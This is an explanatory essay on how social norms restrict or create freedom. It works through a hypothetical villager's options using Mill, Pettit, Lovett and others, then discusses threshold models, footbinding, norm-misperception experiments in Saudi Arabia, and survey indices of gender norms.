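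Mill also wanted people to be free to choose their company. In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, the book's fourth chapter, he argued that we may avoid someone whose way of life we dislike, so long as we don't parade the avoidance. We may also warn others about him and choose to do favours for other people instead. But if his conduct mainly concerns himself, we may not make him suffer in order to punish him. Mill admitted that the treatment he permitted could by itself make a person suffer severely.

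Wilkinson (2020), in *Mill's On Liberty and Social Pressure*, explains that Mill counts social pressure as interference only when people intend it as punishment. Critics see no real difference between the pressure Mill forbids and the pressure he allows, and think that anyone who valued liberty highly would allow less pressure. Wilkinson defends Mill's distinction as coherent.

One way to apply Mill's line in Mina's village is to see whether a neighbour minds what other people do. If he avoids Mina because he dislikes her company, he has no reason to care whether the woman next door lends Mina money. If he scolds that woman for lending, he is probably trying to punish Mina. Another neighbour may like Mina but avoid her because he fears what the others would say. He isn't punishing anyone, so Mill seems to allow what he does. Yet if all twelve neighbours were like him, Mina would be as isolated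 as if they had all set out to punish her, so she can lose the same options even when every neighbour does only what Mill seems to allow.

### At the mercy of the neighbours

Suppose the neighbours mellow, and the chance that they would shun Mina falls from one half to one in a hundred. On Carter's count she can now expect 11.96 combinations, almost as many as a woman in a village with no such norm. Philip Pettit, the best-known defender of what philosophers call republican freedom, would say that she is still unfree. In his theory, a person is unfree if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. He calls this domination, and his theory counts a slave as dominated even if the master is kind.

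Lawless (2017), in *Agency in Social Context*, reports Pettit's argument that such power changes the options themselves. Someone who could choose P, Q or R now has the options "P if the other person allows it", "Q if he allows it" and "R if he allows it". Mina's option is therefore "job C if the village allows it".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans hold that powerful people can't reduce domination by restraining themselves, because something outside them has to check their power. Pettit's example, which Lawless retells, is a patient who can't raise his hand without a physical therapist's help. If the law guarantees affordable treatment, no particular person can decide whether he gets it, so he depends on help without being dominated. Likewise, if a bank would lend to Mina on published terms and she could afford to rent a room, her neighbours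 could despise her just as much without having much power over her. A campaign to change the neighbours' minds might raise Carter's count by the same amount, but she would then depend on them not changing their minds back.

Republicans also point to people who avoid interference by pleasing whoever could interfere. Mina might keep her neighbours friendly for years by running their errands. If domination required actual interference, nobody would be dominating her. Defenders of negative freedom can answer that she can no longer both refuse their errands and keep their goodwill. The two theories then disagree only about neighbours so kind that they would help her whatever she did. Pettit's theory implies that even these neighbours dominate her if only their kindness restrains them. Critics think this goes too far, because a devoted nurse would then dominate her patients, and a gentle giant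 everyone weaker than himself.

### Free under the law but not within the norms

A check on power has to distinguish legitimate interference from arbitrary interference. For Pettit, interference is not arbitrary if the people affected can force it to follow interests that they share and can openly acknowledge. Citizens have to work out these interests together, using their society's existing values. Coffee argues in *Two Spheres of Domination* (2015) that this leaves some citizens exposed to domination. Even a principle that everyone accepts gets its meaning from a cultural history, so using it may marginalise some groups. He therefore distinguishes freedom under a law that upholds the common good, as a society's norms define it, from freedom within that system of norms. People can have the first kind of freedom and still be dominated through those norms, and he thinks marginalised groups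 are especially at risk.

Suppose Mina complains to the village council about being shunned. The council lets everyone speak, and everyone, including Mina, agrees that people should be free to do respectable work. But men decided long ago which jobs were respectable for a woman, and job C was not one of them. The councillors can dismiss her complaint without breaking a rule or wishing her any harm.

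Pettit accepts a conclusion much like this. Coffee cites a passage in which Pettit says that if people's beliefs prevent them from acknowledging a common interest in reducing husbands' domination of their wives, the state has no authority to act. Coffee contrasts this with the view of Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer on women's rights. On Coffee's reading, she thought women were dominated both by unequal laws and by public opinion, which prevented anyone from challenging those laws. She concluded that opinion had to change before women could be secure under the law.

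Coffee also mentions a 2012 index covering economic opportunity, education, health and political power. Even in the Nordic countries, which many people think have done most for equality between the sexes, men were 15 to 20 per cent ahead. This suggests that considerable inequality remains after legal reform, but an index of outcomes doesn't measure how much of the gap comes from norms.

His remedy is to empower people to bring their own perspectives into public discussion and so partly reshape the norms behind it. He regards this power as part of freedom itself. It would give Mina a real chance to change what her village means by "respectable", a chance her twelve combinations don't include. But she might argue well and still lose, leaving her as exposed to shunning as before.

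### A norm with nobody in charge

Nobody in the village gives orders about job C. This is a difficulty for Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett, who hold that only agents can dominate, because twelve neighbours are not obviously an agent. If the mere possibility of their combining against Mina were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, because, as the political theorist Keith Dowding pointed out, for anything a person might do, some coalition of other people could stop her.

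Lovett's answer depends on how easily a group can act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with students who could, if they all wanted to, drive their professor out of the classroom. But a student who stood up to do this would normally have no reason to expect the others to follow. When a homeless man enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, however, the diners and waiters can count on each other to throw him out. Lovett calls a group like the diners and waiters a latent team, meaning that its members have already solved their coordination problem or are about to.

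A social norm can solve that problem, because it depends on what people expect of one another. If each of Mina's neighbours expects the others to refuse her a loan, and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, they can act together without a leader or a meeting. Republicans can therefore say that the neighbours dominate her, though nobody planned it and none of them could do it alone.

Other cases are harder to explain this way. In one of Lawless's examples, a woman asks an estate agent to sell her house, and he cheerfully asks when he can talk to her husband. He doesn't stop her from selling it, and he didn't invent the idea that men speak for their households. The philosopher Sharon Krause recalls her mother telling her to take smaller, more ladylike steps, and we might think the same norm dominated them both. The philosophers Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that norms and institutions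 can themselves dominate people by giving them unequal standing. Republicans usually reply that norms and institutions only give some people power over others, and that only people can dominate.

The best argument for the structural view concerns someone whom nobody dominates yet. Suppose a woman in the village can't survive unless a relative or a husband takes her in, and whoever does so will have power over her. Before she chooses, no particular person dominates her, but she isn't free to refuse them all. Nineteenth-century labour republicans made the same complaint about workers who could choose their boss but could not do without one. The woman can't both survive and be under nobody's power, and an observer can record that loss without settling who or what dominates her.

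Making people equally powerful does not solve the problem either. In 2018 Andreas Schmidt described two perfectly matched gunslingers in a state of nature, either of whom could kill the other by drawing first. If domination is an uncontrolled power to interfere, each dominates the other. A village could be in a similar position if it condemned job C for both men and women, and everyone feared being shunned and helped to shun others. Nobody would be anyone's master, but everyone would depend on everyone else's goodwill and risk losing the same combinations.

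Callum Zavos MacRae replied in 2024 that the gunslingers are at each other's mercy but do not dominate each other, because the complaint against slaveholders and tyrants was always about unequal status. Gädeke supports this reading with the example of a man who has just escaped slavery and mugs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he has complete power over his victim, but he is still the one who is dominated, because law and custom rank him below the slaveholder. On this view, a village would dominate women if it closed job C only to them, but might dominate nobody if it closed the job to everybody.

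Unequal status seems to be a distinct wrong that deserves its own record. But if we measured only domination in this sense, we would miss the options that villagers lose when strict norms confine them all equally.

### Norms that create options

Some of the other norms in Mina's village give her options. The loan and the place in the family house presumably exist because people there think neighbours should help each other and families should house their daughters.

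Lawless argues that many actions are possible only within relationships that other people recognise. A person alone with a chessboard can move the pieces, but she can't put an opponent in check. Making a promise or claiming a place in a queue also requires other people who understand what she is doing. Lawless calls these essentially social actions, and he says that a person has the standing to perform one when she has the relationships it requires. The same relationships make her vulnerable, because a chess player can capture pieces only in a game that lets her opponent capture hers.

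Lawless concludes that freedom means having the right standings, and can't mean escaping other people's power to interfere. Women in a patriarchal society have the wrong standings, such as the standing to advise on the sale of a house but not to decide it. One might object that chess players choose to play, while Mina never chose her village's norms. Lawless answers that even choosing to enter a game or a marriage requires a standing that comes from existing relationships. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to be free of all norms, but it doesn't help Mina decide which norms to keep. Lawless also leaves open which rights a free person must have.

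The norm that borrowers repay their debts shows how a norm can add options. Suppose no court enforces small debts and nobody in a village lends without expecting repayment. Under the norm, Mina can do without a loan, borrow and repay, or borrow and keep the money, which the village condemns. Her neighbours can keep their savings, give them away, or lend them and get them back.

If the norm against keeping borrowed money disappeared, nobody would lend to Mina. She could no longer borrow and repay, or borrow and keep the money. Her neighbours could no longer lend and get their savings back. Everyone would have fewer options, including anyone who had hoped to cheat. If we assumed that every norm only removes options, we would wrongly conclude that Mina would gain one.

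The table shows how the two norms affect Mina's twelve combinations, if the village shuns women in condemned jobs with probability one half.

| Does the village condemn jobs C and D? | Do borrowers repay? | Combinations Mina can expect |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 |
| no | yes | 12 |
| yes | no | 7 |
| no | no | 8 |

Without the repayment norm, all four combinations that include a loan disappear, leaving eight. If the village still condemns jobs C and D, she also loses, on average, one of the two that combine a condemned job with a place in the family house. She would therefore gain two combinations if the norm about jobs ended, but lose three if the norm about debts ended. The neighbours might enforce both norms in the same way, by refusing to help anyone who breaks them, so we can't tell from the sanctions alone which norm confines her and have to ask what people would do without each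 norm.

Norms against violence work in a similar way. They restrict people who want to attack someone, but they let everyone else walk home at night. They can also reduce domination. A caregiver is always physically able to hurt the person she looks after, but if social or legal penalties make that risky enough, the person in her care can ignore the possibility. Similarly, husbands have less power over their wives when neighbours shun men for beating them, even though shunning women for taking job C gives the neighbours power over Mina.

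A norm that creates options can still treat people unfairly. Lawless describes a street where plebeians step aside for patricians, which prevents collisions but puts the whole burden on the plebeians. If everyone kept to the left, there would be just as few collisions, and no one would have to give way because of rank. Almost any rule looks good compared with chaos, so we should compare a norm with other norms that would do the same job.

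Norms of mutual help can also burden the people who give the help. Muldoon (2018), in *Understanding Norms and Changing Them*, notes that someone who earns more than she immediately needs may have to lend or give the surplus to relatives and friends. Mina's loan may therefore depend on a norm that gives her cousin a reason to earn less.

### When the state steps back

Muldoon also argues that efforts to reduce state coercion can create informal coercion that is harmful and hard to remove. Suppose the district used to fine women for taking job C, and the villagers left the matter to the courts. If the district repealed the law while the villagers still disapproved, they might start to shun women who took the job. Mina would then risk losing her home instead of paying a fine, though she would seem freer if we counted only laws.

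Keeping the fine would hardly be a good solution, and the district could also try to weaken the norm. Muldoon associates a diagnostic approach to norms with David Hume and with supporting norms, and a design approach with Mill. If Mill is right that norms can coerce people who harm nobody, governments will sometimes need the design approach. Because that approach is complex, Muldoon suggests following Antanas Mockus, a former mayor of Bogotá, who recommended changing norms through deliberation. In Mina's village, deliberation would run into the problem Coffee describes, because the people discussing job C would start from an idea of respectable work that men had shaped.

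## Costs that depend on what others do and believe

So far, the chance that the village would shun Mina has been one half, whatever other women did. In a real village, it would probably depend on what they did. Neighbours can refuse one woman a loan without losing much, but if half the families in the street had a daughter in job C, refusing them all would leave the neighbours with few people to borrow from. The sanction cost of an action therefore often falls as more people take it. It can also rise, if people tolerate one person taking the action but panic when ten do.

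### Ten women and one job

Suppose ten women could take job C. If only one of them does, the village shuns her with probability one half, and each additional woman in the job lowers that probability by five percentage points. As before, a woman loses 100 units if the village shuns her. The first woman to take the job faces an expected loss of 50 units, the second faces 45, and a woman who joins nine others faces only 5. Each woman takes the job if she values it above job A by more than her expected loss.

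Suppose ten women value job C more than job A by 52 units, 47, 42 and so on, in steps of five, down to 7. The first woman takes job C because 52 is more than the cost of 50. That lowers the cost to 45, so the second takes it too, and eventually all ten do. If the second woman had valued it at 43 instead of 47, she would have stayed away, and so would the third, who values it at 42. The table shows how small differences like this affect the outcome.

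| How much more the ten women value job C than job A | Average | Women who take job C |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 47, 42, 37 … 7 | 29.5 | 10 |
| 52, 43, 42, 37 … 7 | 29.1 | 1 |
| 48, 47, 42, 37 … 7 | 29.1 | 0 |

The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced this kind of model in 1978. In it, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins them. In his example, 100 people stand in a square, with one person at each threshold for rioting from 0 to 99. All of them end up rioting. If we replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, only one person riots. We therefore can't infer the preferences of a group's members from what the group does.

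In 1991, the economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. People who privately opposed their governments had supported them in public, so nobody could tell how many people would join a protest once it reached a certain size.

In the third village in the table, nobody takes job C, but all ten women would be better off if they all took it. Even to the woman who cares least about it, the job is worth 7, and she would face a cost of 5. They would not all have to agree in advance, because if the two keenest women went together, each would face a cost of 45, which is less than the job is worth to either, and the other eight would follow one by one. If job D works the same way, a woman who would be alone in a condemned job can expect 10 of her twelve combinations, and a woman joined by nine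 others can expect 11.8. No woman can bring about that increase by herself.

### The locked room

An option can also depend on others not taking it. G. A. Cohen gave an example when he asked whether workers are forced to sell their labour. Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Whoever takes the key to the door can leave, but the door will then shut on the other nine for good. If nobody tries, each of them is free to leave, but Cohen held that they are collectively unfree because they cannot all leave. He thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position, since any one of them might rise out of the working class but the class as a whole could not.

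Schmidt, in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares this room with another that everyone can leave, one after the other. If nobody leaves either room, adding up what each person is free to do seems to give the same total for both, although people in the second room are plainly freer. We could correct the total by adding the freedom of the group, but we would then have to decide which groups count, and each person belongs to many, such as everyone who shares her surname. Schmidt prefers to count a collective possibility only when it is also a freedom for individuals. For example, a man can skate in a formation team only if the others join in, but doing so is still one of his own freedoms.

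Schmidt therefore argues that each prisoner's own position is bad because the other prisoners dominate him. Any prisoner could take away almost all the freedom of the other nine by walking out. A prisoner could protect himself by leaving first, but that would lock up the others for life. Schmidt compares him to a woman who can stop a man from humiliating her in public only by shooting him.

We might instead say that people are free to do something only if they could all do it at once. But as the philosopher John Gray had already pointed out, a telephone network can't carry everyone's calls at the same time, and nobody thinks this makes its subscribers unfree. Matthew Kramer answers that leaving without trapping anyone is a more valuable freedom than leaving and trapping nine people. Schmidt replies with a variant in which the nine are criminals who would serve only the sentences they deserve,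 while the tenth prisoner is innocent and must wait two hours before he may leave. The innocent prisoner would wrong nobody by leaving, but during those two hours any of the others could lock him up for life.

If we list only what each person can do alone, we overstate what the ten prisoners can do together and understate what the ten women can. Schmidt's skater example suggests a way to include the women's joint option without counting the freedom of a group. Taking job C alongside nine others is one of Mina's freedoms, and its weight depends on how likely the others are to join her. They are unlikely to join her if the women have never discussed the job. A firm agreement would raise each woman's own count of freedoms before anyone had started work.

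But the women would then depend on each other. Suppose all ten in the third village have taken job C and the keenest one leaves. The woman who cares least about the job now faces a cost of 10 for a gain of 7, so she leaves too. That raises the cost for the rest, who leave one at a time until nobody is left. This assumes that the villagers would resume shunning as readily as they gave it up. After a few years they may not, but until then the keenest woman has a power over the others that no telephone subscriber has, though less than a prisoner has in Cohen's room.

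### How families stopped binding feet

For centuries, Chinese families faced a problem like that of the ten women. Because a girl with unbound feet had little hope of marrying, even parents who hated footbinding continued it. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that these families could stop only if they stopped together. From the late nineteenth century, reformers taught that natural feet were healthier and that people in other countries did not bind feet. They also founded associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

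The promise about sons made it safe to keep the promise about daughters, because it guaranteed that some men would marry a girl with natural feet. An association needed only enough families to marry among themselves, and could then recruit others. No family had to be the first to sacrifice a daughter's marriage prospects. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, footbinding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899, and had disappeared by 1919. A threshold model predicts this pattern of slow decline followed by rapid decline.

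Other causes could produce the same pattern. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argued in 2017 that mothers bound girls' feet partly to keep them sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that the practice died out when factory cloth made this work worthless. If so, the benefit of binding fell at the same time as the cost of stopping, so we can't tell from the speed of the change how much the pledges contributed. The pledges also harmed women whose feet were already bound, because each family that joined left them fewer men to marry.

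### When people are wrong about each other

The ten women may know what everyone in the village thinks and still be unable to act alone. People can also keep to a norm because they are mistaken about what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. Someone who thinks she is in a small minority keeps quiet, and her silence helps convince others that they are in one too. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, give the example of white Americans in 1968, most of whom greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

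The same three economists tested in Saudi Arabia whether correcting such a mistake changes what people do. Fewer than 15 per cent of Saudi women had jobs in 2017, and husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. That October, they brought together 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35 and with at least some college education. The men met in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each man knew 15 of the others in his group.

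The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked each man how many of the others in the room had agreed, and offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figures for their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

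| Outcome | Men who did not see the figures | Men who saw the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign his wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess at the share of neighbours who agreed | 43.9% | 56.6% |

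Chance could easily explain the difference in employment, but not the others. The difference in interviews is proportionally large, but it amounts to about two wives in one group and eleven in the other. The interview figures also rely on what husbands said, and the researchers could use follow-up answers from only about three-quarters of the men. Bursztyn and colleagues add that they can't easily separate the lasting effect of the men's new beliefs from the effect of more wives being signed up to a service that sent job advertisements.

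If false beliefs about other men were the obstacle, correcting them should have raised sign-ups most among men who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent among those men and did not rise among men who had guessed too high. This is the expected pattern, but the difference between the two groups was not large enough to rule out chance.

To check whether men were only being polite about working women, the researchers surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. Of those asked directly, 82 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Others said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without the statement about women gave an estimate of 80 per cent, so politeness explains little of the support. In this survey, 92 per cent of men underestimated how many others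 agreed.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the information to women. About 300 women who had shown interest in making survey calls from home could choose between that job and a version of it in shopping malls at 20 per cent higher pay. Only 18 per cent of those told nothing about men's opinions chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among women told that 82 per cent of young married men supported women's right to work outside the home. These women were also more likely to turn up and do the job. The experiment covered one day's work, but the researchers could record jobs the women actually did, which they could not do through the follow-up calls to husbands.

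### Beyond Riyadh

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, asked 66,214 people in 60 countries similar questions. In every country, most men and most women supported women's freedom to work outside the home, and people underestimated that support. In Tanzania and Turkey, for example, more than 80 per cent of men supported this freedom, but people believed that most men did not.

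Such mistakes can also make a society look less conservative than it is. The same survey asked whether employers should give women priority for leadership positions. In Canada, people believed that almost 70 per cent of women wanted this, though most did not. In South Africa, more than 90 per cent of men supported it, but people thought only a minority did. The researchers attribute much of the pattern to people overestimating how many hold the less common view and exaggerating how much men's and women's views differ. Because these tendencies seem to exist everywhere, a single announcement may not correct the mistakes for long.

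A woman deciding whether to take a job also cares more about what her relatives and neighbours think than about national opinion. In an experiment in the United States, changing people's beliefs about the whole country also changed their beliefs about their own state and workplace. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) report that actual and perceived support both correlate with higher female employment, but people may well infer support from seeing women at work.

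Later work in Saudi Arabia suggests that correcting a single belief may change little. For *A Family of Norms* (2023), Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh three times in 2020. Like the married men, the students underestimated support for women working outside the home. But only 14 per cent of the male students and 23 per cent of the female students disagreed that family life suffers when a mother works full-time, and the students did not overestimate how many others disagreed. Telling them how many fellow students supported women working outside the home had a negative effect on one related belief and no effect on the others.

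A Saudi man can therefore agree that women should be allowed to work and still disapprove when his neighbour's wife leaves a small child at home. A mother may be right to expect that disapproval. Alkhuzam and colleagues also cite a review by Bursztyn and Yang (2022), which found that corrections of this kind have larger effects immediately than later.

In *Information and Social Norms*, Aloud, Al-Rashood and their co-authors report that female students at a Saudi university underestimated how much their female classmates expected to work. Students who learned the truth raised their own expectations of working, even when the researchers also prompted them to think about their parents. But the prompt made them more likely to expect a job in education, which is more socially acceptable for women, possibly because they were looking for work their parents would accept. These results concern the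 students' plans, not the jobs they went on to take.

### Did she have the option all along?

One person's false belief can remove another person's option. Suppose a man in Riyadh would gladly have let his wife work, but refused because he wrongly expected other men to despise him. He could have agreed at any time and lost nothing. Although his refusal rested on a mistake, his wife was not free to take a job, because he would have stopped her if she had tried.

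The same thing can happen among neighbours. Most villagers privately approve of job C, but each may still shun Mina for taking it because he thinks the others would turn on him if he didn't. In that case Mina is right to expect shunning, even if she is wrong about why. The Saudi experiments measured opinions and decisions about work, but not how other people treated the women who took jobs.

We therefore count Mina's options in three ways: those she has, given what others would actually do; those she believes she has; and those she would have if everyone, including her, learned what the others think and knew that the others had learned it too. The table gives these counts for four situations, with a 50% chance of shunning wherever it is a real danger.

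| Situation | Available | What she believes is available | Available after everyone learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody minds and nobody would shun her, but she expects an even chance of it | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Nobody minds, but neighbours might shun her for fear of each other, and she expects this | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| The same, but someone has told Mina alone that nobody minds | 10 | 12 | 12 |
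| The neighbours do mind and might shun her, and she knows it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Mina had all twelve combinations from the start only in the first situation. She may still have avoided job C involuntarily there, but telling her the truth would be enough to help her. In the second situation, telling only Mina the truth would put her in the third, where she could lose her home by trusting an accurate report of what people think. Anyone advising her, including an AI system, has to find out what her neighbours would do as well as what they privately believe.

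Mina's count and her beliefs are the same in the second situation as in the fourth, so an observer who recorded only those would think the two villages equally restrictive. He could tell them apart only by asking the neighbours in private. In the second village, the neighbours could remove the danger by learning the truth together, perhaps at a meeting where everyone could see how the others voted. Telling each of them separately might not work, because a neighbour who knows that nobody minds may still fear people who haven't heard. More of the men in Riyadh signed their wives up after seeing the figures on their own phones, although they could not be sure who else had seen them. But signing up was private, whereas neighbours can see a wife go out to work every morning.

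## How surveys and indices of freedom count norms

The 50% chance that Mina's village would shun her is an invented number. Researchers who compare the freedom of real people rarely have such numbers and rely mostly on questionnaires, so whether an action that others condemn counts as an option tends to depend on how the question is worded.

### What a person is able to do and be

Many of these researchers start from the capability approach, which Amartya Sen founded and Martha Nussbaum developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines a person's capabilities as the things she can do or be if she chooses, such as being educated, getting married or travelling. A capability she has realised is called a functioning. Two people with the same money and public services can have different capabilities, because other conditions, called conversion factors, affect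 what each can do with those resources.

Ingrid Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, divides conversion factors into personal, social and environmental ones, and lists social norms among the social ones. One of her examples is a bicycle, which does little for someone who never learned to ride or has no paved roads nearby. It may also do little for a woman who rides well and lives on a good road if a norm forbids women to cycle without a male relative.

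On this approach, Mina's capability to do job C depends on the village's norm as well as her skills and a willing employer, much as it would depend on having a road to get there. But the approach doesn't specify how harsh a norm has to be to remove a capability, and the encyclopedia's wording allows two answers in Mina's case. If capabilities are what people can achieve if they choose to, she has this one, since she only has to apply. If they are freedoms "cleared of any potential obstacles", she lacks it, since an even chance of losing her home is surely an obstacle. Taken strictly, though, the second wording would leave people with almost no capabilities, because nearly everything worth doing could offend somebody.

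A researcher could avoid part of this problem by treating "doing job C while living in the family house" as a separate functioning. That means counting combinations, which surveys hardly ever ask about.

### Rating what is appropriate

In 1974 the psychologists Richard Price and Dennis Bouffard asked 52 American students to rate, from 0 to 9, how appropriate each of 15 behaviours was in each of 15 situations. The average rating for a situation shows how much it constrains people. A student could do nearly anything in her own room, for example, but very little in church.

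Michele Gelfand and her co-authors used a similar grid in a 2011 study of 33 nations. They also asked people about their country as a whole, including whether others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. They called a nation "tight" if it had strong norms and little tolerance for people who broke them. Pakistan came out tightest and Ukraine loosest.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest grid of behaviours and situations so far in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. In 2023 and 2024 they surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours, such as arguing, crying and flirting, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Each person rated some of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. People largely agreed across societies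 about which behaviours suited which situations, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies.

The researchers compared these answers with Gelfand's from 2000 to 2003 and found that norms had become slightly more permissive overall, by about 0.03 points on the six-point scale. Norms for some behaviours changed more. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison, and listening to music on headphones in 21, but flirting became more acceptable in only four and arguing in three.

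A grid like this keeps every condemned action but gives it a low rating, which looks like the discount some theorists would apply to job C. But the rating measures only how much people disapprove, not what they would do about it. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that they measured norms only through ratings of appropriateness, and that how people enforce norms across these behaviours and situations remains an open question. Two societies could both rate a kiss in the park as extremely inappropriate, even if passers-by would stare at the couple in one and the couple's families would beat them in the other.

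The people who answered the survey may also not be the people who punish. The average respondent was 27 years old and many were students, whereas the villagers who decide whether to shun Mina probably include her aunts. The published analysis also doesn't distinguish who is acting. Some survey questions varied the actor's gender, but the researchers kept these for a later report, so a single rating for flirting in a park covers both men and women. To comply with local ethics reviews, they also left out kissing in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so the grid has no ratings for them in some of the places where the norms may be strictest.

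### Asking whether she may go out

Interviewers for household surveys often ask women about their own lives. In India's National Family Health Survey, they ask each woman whether she is usually allowed to go alone, only with someone else, or not at all to three destinations: the market, a health facility, and places outside the village or community. In the 2019–21 round, about 42 per cent of women said they could go to all three alone.

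Walking to the market is legal and possible for an Indian woman, but this question treats it as missing from her options if her family forbids it. The question also comes closer than a grid to what Carter's count requires, because answering it requires a woman to think about what other people would do if she tried to go. The answer is still crude, since "not allowed" covers both a husband who would sulk for an evening and one who would break her arm. The wording also directs her attention to whoever gives permission at home, when she may be more worried about gossip in the street.

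Small changes in wording can reverse the result. The Demographic and Health Surveys, an international programme of household surveys, have long asked women what makes it hard for them to get treatment when they are ill. Interviewers read out a list that includes getting permission to go, and the woman says whether each item is a big problem. Suppose she must always ask her husband, and he always agrees. She can truthfully say that permission is not a big problem, and the survey will record no obstacle. If the interviewer had asked whether she needed permission, she would have said yes. Pettit would want the survey to ask whether she needs permission, since he thinks she is unfree as long as her husband could refuse. Someone who counts only what others would prevent might be satisfied with asking whether permission is a big problem.

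### Asking why she does it

The Relative Autonomy Index, which psychologists developed from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's work on motivation, measures people's reasons. The designers of the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index adapted it for rural households. In their original version, a respondent considers some area of her life and says how true three statements are, from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true):

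- she acts as she does partly because she would get into trouble with someone if she acted differently;
- she acts as she does so that others don't think poorly of her;
- she acts as she does because she personally thinks it is right.

Her score is

RAI = 3 × (thinks it right) − 1 × (others' opinion) − 2 × (trouble)

The Relative Autonomy Index runs from −9, for someone who acts only from fear of trouble and of what others think, to +9, for someone who acts only from conviction. Ana Vaz, Pierre Pratley and Sabina Alkire used it in a study of Chad published in 2016 and found that women's motives were on average less autonomous than men's.

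Suppose we want to know how free two women are to move around, and we have this index and a record of whether each goes to the market alone. Mina goes alone every week because the aunts who own the house send her and would be furious if she refused. Asha always takes a companion because she has thought about it and believes that women should.

| | Goes to the market alone | Trouble | Others' opinion | Thinks it right | RAI |
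|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | yes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 − 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Asha | no | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 − 2 − 2 = +8 |

Asha is less mobile than Mina if judged by what she does, but much freer if judged by her reasons. Neither result is wrong, though they would lead to different decisions. An organisation that used the record of trips might offer Asha help she doesn't want and overlook Mina, who can't say no to her aunts.

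Neither measure shows what would happen if Asha went out alone. If the village began to beat women who walked by themselves, she would still take a companion, and her score would stay at +8 as long as conviction remained her reason. The Relative Autonomy Index does not count condemned actions. It falls when a woman avoids such an action out of fear, and it would rise if her village indoctrinated her. It is useful for distinguishing Asha's agreement from Mina's fear, but only alongside a separate record of what other people would do.

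### Scoring whole countries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the Social Institutions and Gender Index. The OECD's *Social Institutions and Gender* describes the index as a measure of discrimination against women in four areas: the family, physical integrity, access to resources and assets, and civil liberty. Scores run from 0 (no discrimination) to 1 (very high discrimination).

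The OECD's *SIGI 2023 Global Report* (2023) presents the fifth edition of the Social Institutions and Gender Index, which covers 179 countries. Legal experts answered 173 questions about formal and informal laws, and the index also covers social norms and practices. The report found that 40 per cent of women and girls live in countries where discrimination is high or very high. Discrimination was highest within the family, a category that includes unequal inheritance, early marriage and unequal sharing of housework.

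The index treats norms and practices as restrictions alongside laws, so it counts a socially condemned action as restricted. If daughters may legally inherit land but their brothers expect them to sign it away, reforming the statute shouldn't be enough to give the country a perfect score. However, a single number mixes restrictions of different kinds. Two countries could have the same score although one bans women from certain jobs and in the other people only shun women who take them. The first country's government would need to repeal the ban, but the second has no ban to repeal.

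The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) bases its Gender Social Norms Index on opinions alone. *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023) uses responses to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, from 80 countries and territories that contain 85 per cent of the world's people. It classes certain answers to seven questions as biased.

| Statement or practice | Answers that count as biased | Share of people with this bias |
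|---|---|---|
| Men make better political leaders than women | agree, strongly agree | 49% |
| Equal rights for women are essential to democracy | 0 to 7 on a scale up to 10 | about a quarter |
| University is more important for men | agree, strongly agree | 28% |
| Men should have more right to a job | agree | 46% |
| Men make better business executives | agree, strongly agree | 43% |
| A man beating his wife | 2 to 10, where 1 means it is never justifiable | about a quarter |
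| Abortion | 1, where 1 means it is never justifiable | 58% |

UNDP's *GSNI 2023 technical note* (2023) describes the last two questions as proxies for intimate partner violence and reproductive rights. The index counts someone who chooses 2 on the scale as biased on the wife-beating question but not on the abortion question.

The main index is the share of people with at least one bias, which is close to 90 per cent. A person who is biased on all seven questions therefore counts the same as someone whose only bias is thinking that abortion is never justifiable. UNDP also publishes a version that counts people with at least two biases. In the 38 countries and territories with data from both 2010–14 and 2017–22, the share with at least one bias fell only from 86.9 to 84.6 per cent.

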